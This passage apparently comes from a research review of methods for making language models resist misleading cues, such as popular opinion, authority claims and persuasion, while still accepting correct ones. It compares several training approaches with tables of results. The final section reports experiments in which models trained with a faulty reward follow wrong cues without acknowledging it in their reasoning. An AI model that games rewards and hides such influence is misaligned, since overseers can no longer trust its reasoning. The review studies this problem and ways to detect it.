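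| Correct | 90.4% | 71.2% | 89.7% |

Training only on wrong cues gave the best result when the cue was wrong, so a developer who tested only that case would have chosen it. But stability under correct cues fell by 19.2 points. When a question has two options and the cue is always wrong, the model can answer correctly by choosing the other option without reading the question. The model seems to have partly learned this shortcut, which fails when the cue is correct.

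The risk that a model learns to oppose every cue is smaller in consistency training, where the target is the model's own answer without the cue. If that answer matches a wrong cue, training still rewards it, so always opposing the cue would not minimize the loss.

Balanced cues were not enough to produce resistance, however. When the researchers removed the cue-dependent reward term, which favors choices against the cue, stability under wrong cues was only 65.8%, close to the untrained model's 63.6%. Most of the added stability therefore depended on that term. Rewarding accuracy alone might eventually have a similar effect, but the comparison does not cover training much longer than the roughly 110 steps the main run took to converge.

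### Does a correct cue still help?

Wang and colleagues conclude that EIT preserves performance when the cue is correct. Overall accuracy supports this, but it includes both the benefit of the cue and the model's general improvement. Subtracting the model's accuracy without a cue isolates the cue's effect. The table gives this effect for each cue, in percentage points, before and after training.

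| Questions and cue | Effect of a correct cue | Effect of a wrong cue |
|---|---|---|
| Test, popular opinion | +6.8 → +7.5 | −6.9 → −1.1 |
| Validation, popular opinion | +5.1 → −2.5 | −2.9 → −12.1 |
| Test, authority | +5.5 → +3.5 | −3.9 → −8.8 |
| Validation, authority | +3.3 → +8.6 | −5.7 → −6.8 |

On the test set, the model still benefited from the trained cue, popular opinion, when it was correct, and the harm when it was wrong nearly disappeared, as a developer would want. The benefit grew from 30% to 48% as a share of the errors the model made without a cue.

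The validation set, which covers the same subjects as the training data, gave the opposite result. The benefit of a correct cue vanished there, and the harm from a wrong one grew. On both sets, wrong authority cues also did more harm after training, relative to the model's higher accuracy without cues.

These differences are uncertain because the validation set has only 246 questions. The 7.6-point fall in the benefit of correct popular opinion has a standard error of roughly 4 points. Wang and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds and found stable results, but for those runs they report only uncued accuracy and stability under wrong cues.

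A separate experiment tested whether EIT makes a model too sceptical of legitimate authority. The prompts contained expert endorsements of the correct answer. After training, accuracy with the endorsement rose from 84.67% to 89.33%, while accuracy without it fell from 77.33% to 76.67%, so the benefit of the endorsement grew from 7.3 to 12.7 percentage points. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 150 questions, which would mean the benefit grew from 11 questions to 19.

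Wang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model learned to verify claims from authority. But every endorsement in the experiment was correct, so a model that had become more willing to trust any authority would produce the same result. On the main test set, the benefit instead fell from 5.5 to 3.5 points. The evidence rules out a general refusal to use correct cues, but it doesn't show that the model keeps their full benefit.

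A cue that is right half the time would be stronger evidence on questions with more options. With ten options and wrong cues spread evenly, it multiplies the odds of the option it names by 9 against each alternative, so rewarding accuracy would teach the model to follow it. By the 1/k rule, a cue on these questions would have to be right 10% of the time to be uninformative. Wang and colleagues tested their trained model on ten-option questions without retraining it. Stability rose from 84.4% to 87.2% under wrong popular opinion and from 37.5% to 50.8% under wrong authority, but they did not test correct cues in this format.

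### Comparison with IRM and Group DRO

Wang and colleagues also compared EIT with two methods from the older research. One was IRM, which trains a model to find a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. The other was group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), which minimizes the highest average loss among predefined groups.

Sagawa and colleagues tested Group DRO on the four combinations of bird and background in Waterbirds. The developer must know each training example's group, but the model does not receive it. With ordinary settings, the network fitted every training image, leaving little loss in any group for the method to reduce. With a strong penalty on large weights, Group DRO reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training under ordinary settings. Its average accuracy was 96.6%, only 0.7 points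 below that of ordinary training.

For Qwen3-4B, Wang and colleagues used prompts with a cue and prompts without one as the two environments.

| Method | Accuracy, no cue | Accuracy, wrong popular opinion | Stability, wrong popular opinion | Accuracy, wrong authority | Stability, wrong authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 81.9% | 78.6% | 74.0% | 75.9% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 82.3% | 80.3% | 76.2% | 78.3% | 74.7% |
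| EIT | 84.4% | 83.3% | 80.0% | 75.6% | 72.9% |

EIT did best on the cue it was trained on, but IRM did better on the wrong-authority cue. All the differences are small for a test set of this size, and the comparison does not include correct cues.

The choice of environments may also have put the older methods at a disadvantage. If the cued prompts used the same half-reliable cues as EIT, the cue did not predict the answer in either environment, so IRM had no unstable relation to detect. Group DRO would normally treat correct-cue and wrong-cue prompts as separate groups, so that training could not neglect either. The results therefore compare EIT with only one way of applying these methods, and perhaps not the best.

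### Balancing resistance and acceptance

When a prompt cites popular opinion, the model can check only the option that most people are said to favor. Persuasion-balanced training instead uses conversations in which the other side argues for its own answer. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, generated these conversations automatically from trivia questions.

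Two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered each question independently. They then took turns responding, and at each turn the researchers sampled several responses using different prompts. Some prompts told a model to persuade through logic, emotion or credibility, while others told it to agree or to resist. The responses formed a tree, and each branch ended when the models agreed or after four turns.

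A response's score is 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, plus the scores of all the responses that follow directly from it:

s(response) = correct(response) + Σ s(replies to it).

Each reply's score counts the whole branch of replies below it. In one conversation, a model given the wrong answer "Paul McCartney" replies that the answer is definitely Shirley Bassey. This is correct and leads to two more correct answers, so it scores 3. If the model had accepted McCartney, the branch would have ended in agreement with a score of 0.

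The researchers compared alternative responses to the same conversation, kept pairs whose answers differed, and labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred. A pair trains resistance if the preferred response keeps a correct answer, and acceptance if it adopts a correction. Resistance pairs were more common, so the researchers discarded some to balance the two kinds. They fine-tuned models on the preferred responses and then applied DPO, the preference method that Ma and colleagues later used for joint training on pressure and evidence.

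In a balanced test set, the user challenged a correct answer in half the conversations and corrected a wrong one in the other half. The table shows the share of each half that ended with the right answer.

| Model and training | Correct answer challenged | Wrong answer corrected | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 25.3% | 65.6% | 45.4% |
| Accept only | 20.9% | 62.6% | 41.7% |
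| Resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 43.6% |
| Balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| Accept only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

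Resist-only training lowered each model's acceptance of corrections by 40 to 48 points. It also failed to improve resistance on Llama-3.1-70B, because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer. Balanced training raised resistance by 26 to 35 points, while acceptance of corrections fell by 6.4 points on Mistral and rose slightly on both Llama models. Balanced training, unlike consistency training, was therefore selective.

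Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also predicted whether the balanced Llama-3.1-8B would switch answers. They reached 96.4% accuracy with six features, including the stated confidence of each side and whether the alternative was correct, and 95.9% with only the probabilities that the model assigned to its own answer and to the alternative. The model seems to have learned to compare the plausibility of the two answers. It can then accept a correction that it would not have produced itself, as long as it finds the correction plausible.

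This rule should fail on plausible falsehoods, and other results are consistent with that. In a test where an adversary argued for misinformation, balanced training reduced Llama-3.1-70B's average rate of adopting it from 60.8% to 22.7%. But on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, the rate rose from 31.1% to 55.2% for Mistral and from 32.8% to 44.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Balanced training also lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's initial answers to ordinary trivia questions from 61.6% to 54.7%, while the 70B model's accuracy stayed at 73%. After the objection "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the 70B model's accuracy fell to 40.1% without balanced training but stayed at 73.4% with it.

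*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to harder knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro and to safety questions from SALAD-Bench, where the model must pick the safe option. Llama-3.1-8B answered each question and then faced three rounds of argument for another option. The last column shows acceptance of corrections minus acceptance of misleading arguments, as in the selectivity score from *Wavering Oracles*.

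| Questions and training | Corrections accepted | Misleading arguments accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, untrained | 98.7% | 96.7% | 2.1 |
| Resist only | 14.4% | 6.6% | 7.8 |
| Balanced | 89.4% | 73.5% | 15.9 |
| SALAD-Bench, untrained | 71.7% | 94.2% | −22.5 |
| Resist only | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.6 |
| Balanced | 70.3% | 14.0% | 56.4 |

Balanced training worked much better on the safety questions in SALAD-Bench than on MMLU-Pro, where the balanced model still accepted almost three quarters of the misleading arguments. This is likely because the model knew more of the SALAD-Bench answers and so could better judge the arguments. Before training, its accuracy without any argument was 72.0% on SALAD-Bench but only 37.4% on MMLU-Pro.

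### Learning when to trust a source

A model that can't tell whether an answer is correct could still judge how reliable its source is. In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung trained Qwen2.5-7B to do this when a source states its own reliability.

They first tested preference training that ignores whether a source is reliable. As they increased the weight on accepting testimony relative to resisting bare assertions, the model's acceptance of reliable sources rose from zero to 97%, but its rejection of sources no better than a coin flip fell from 85% to zero. No setting gave high rates of both accepting reliable sources and rejecting unreliable ones.

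Yang and Yeung then built training examples in which evidence in the prompt supports one of two answers with strength p, between about 60% and 90%. A source argues for the other answer and states its own accuracy, r. The model should switch to the source's answer only if r is greater than p, the same rule as for two-option questions with independent errors. A source that is right 75% of the time should overturn an answer with 70% support but not one with 80%, so the model cannot succeed by memorizing which sources to trust.

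| Training | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| None, with the rule stated in the prompt | 72% |
| Supervised training on the correct responses | 50% |
| DPO | 85% |
| IPO, another preference method | 86% |

The preference methods used the same correct responses as the supervised training but paired each with a rejected one. This contrast may have helped the model learn when to switch its answer and when to keep it. This could also partly explain why Gupta and colleagues' modified supervised targets were not selective. But preference training is not always better, as Ma and colleagues' results for Qwen3 showed.

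The trained model was somewhat too cautious, with a reliability threshold for sources about 10 points above the rule's. It decided correctly 81% of the time when the prompt gave reliability as a percentage instead of a decimal, but only 43% of the time when the prompt used a phrase such as "3 of 4 comparable cases".

A more serious weakness is that the model relied on the source's own claim about its reliability. When an independent audit contradicted that claim, the model followed the audit only 25% of the time, down from 46% before training. A dishonest user could exploit this by claiming to be right 95% of the time. Most users state no figure, so the model would have to estimate their reliability by other means.

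### Disclosing the influence of a cue

Another option is to let cues influence the model but train it to disclose when they do, so that a reader can judge whether the influence was justified. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning edited to acknowledge a cue's influence. They then applied reinforcement learning with a faulty reward that favoured wrong answers named by cues, including types of cue absent from the fine-tuning. On those new types, the model followed a cue without acknowledging it in 6% of responses, compared with 88% for a model without the fine-tuning and 99% after BCT. All three models followed nearly every cue, so the difference came from disclosure. The model disclosed the cue's influence in 8% of cue-influenced answers before fine-tuning, 43% after it and 94%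 after reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning lowered accuracy without cues from 73% to 70%. All the cues pointed to wrong answers, so the experiment did not test whether the model kept the benefit of correct ones. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) instead reward reasoning that lets a second model predict what the answer would have been without the cue, which also discourages false admissions of influence. In their comparison, this method raised a combined score for detecting influence and avoiding false alarms by 27 points, while Turpin and colleagues' method raised it by 5, but the improvement did not extend to cues that argue against an option.
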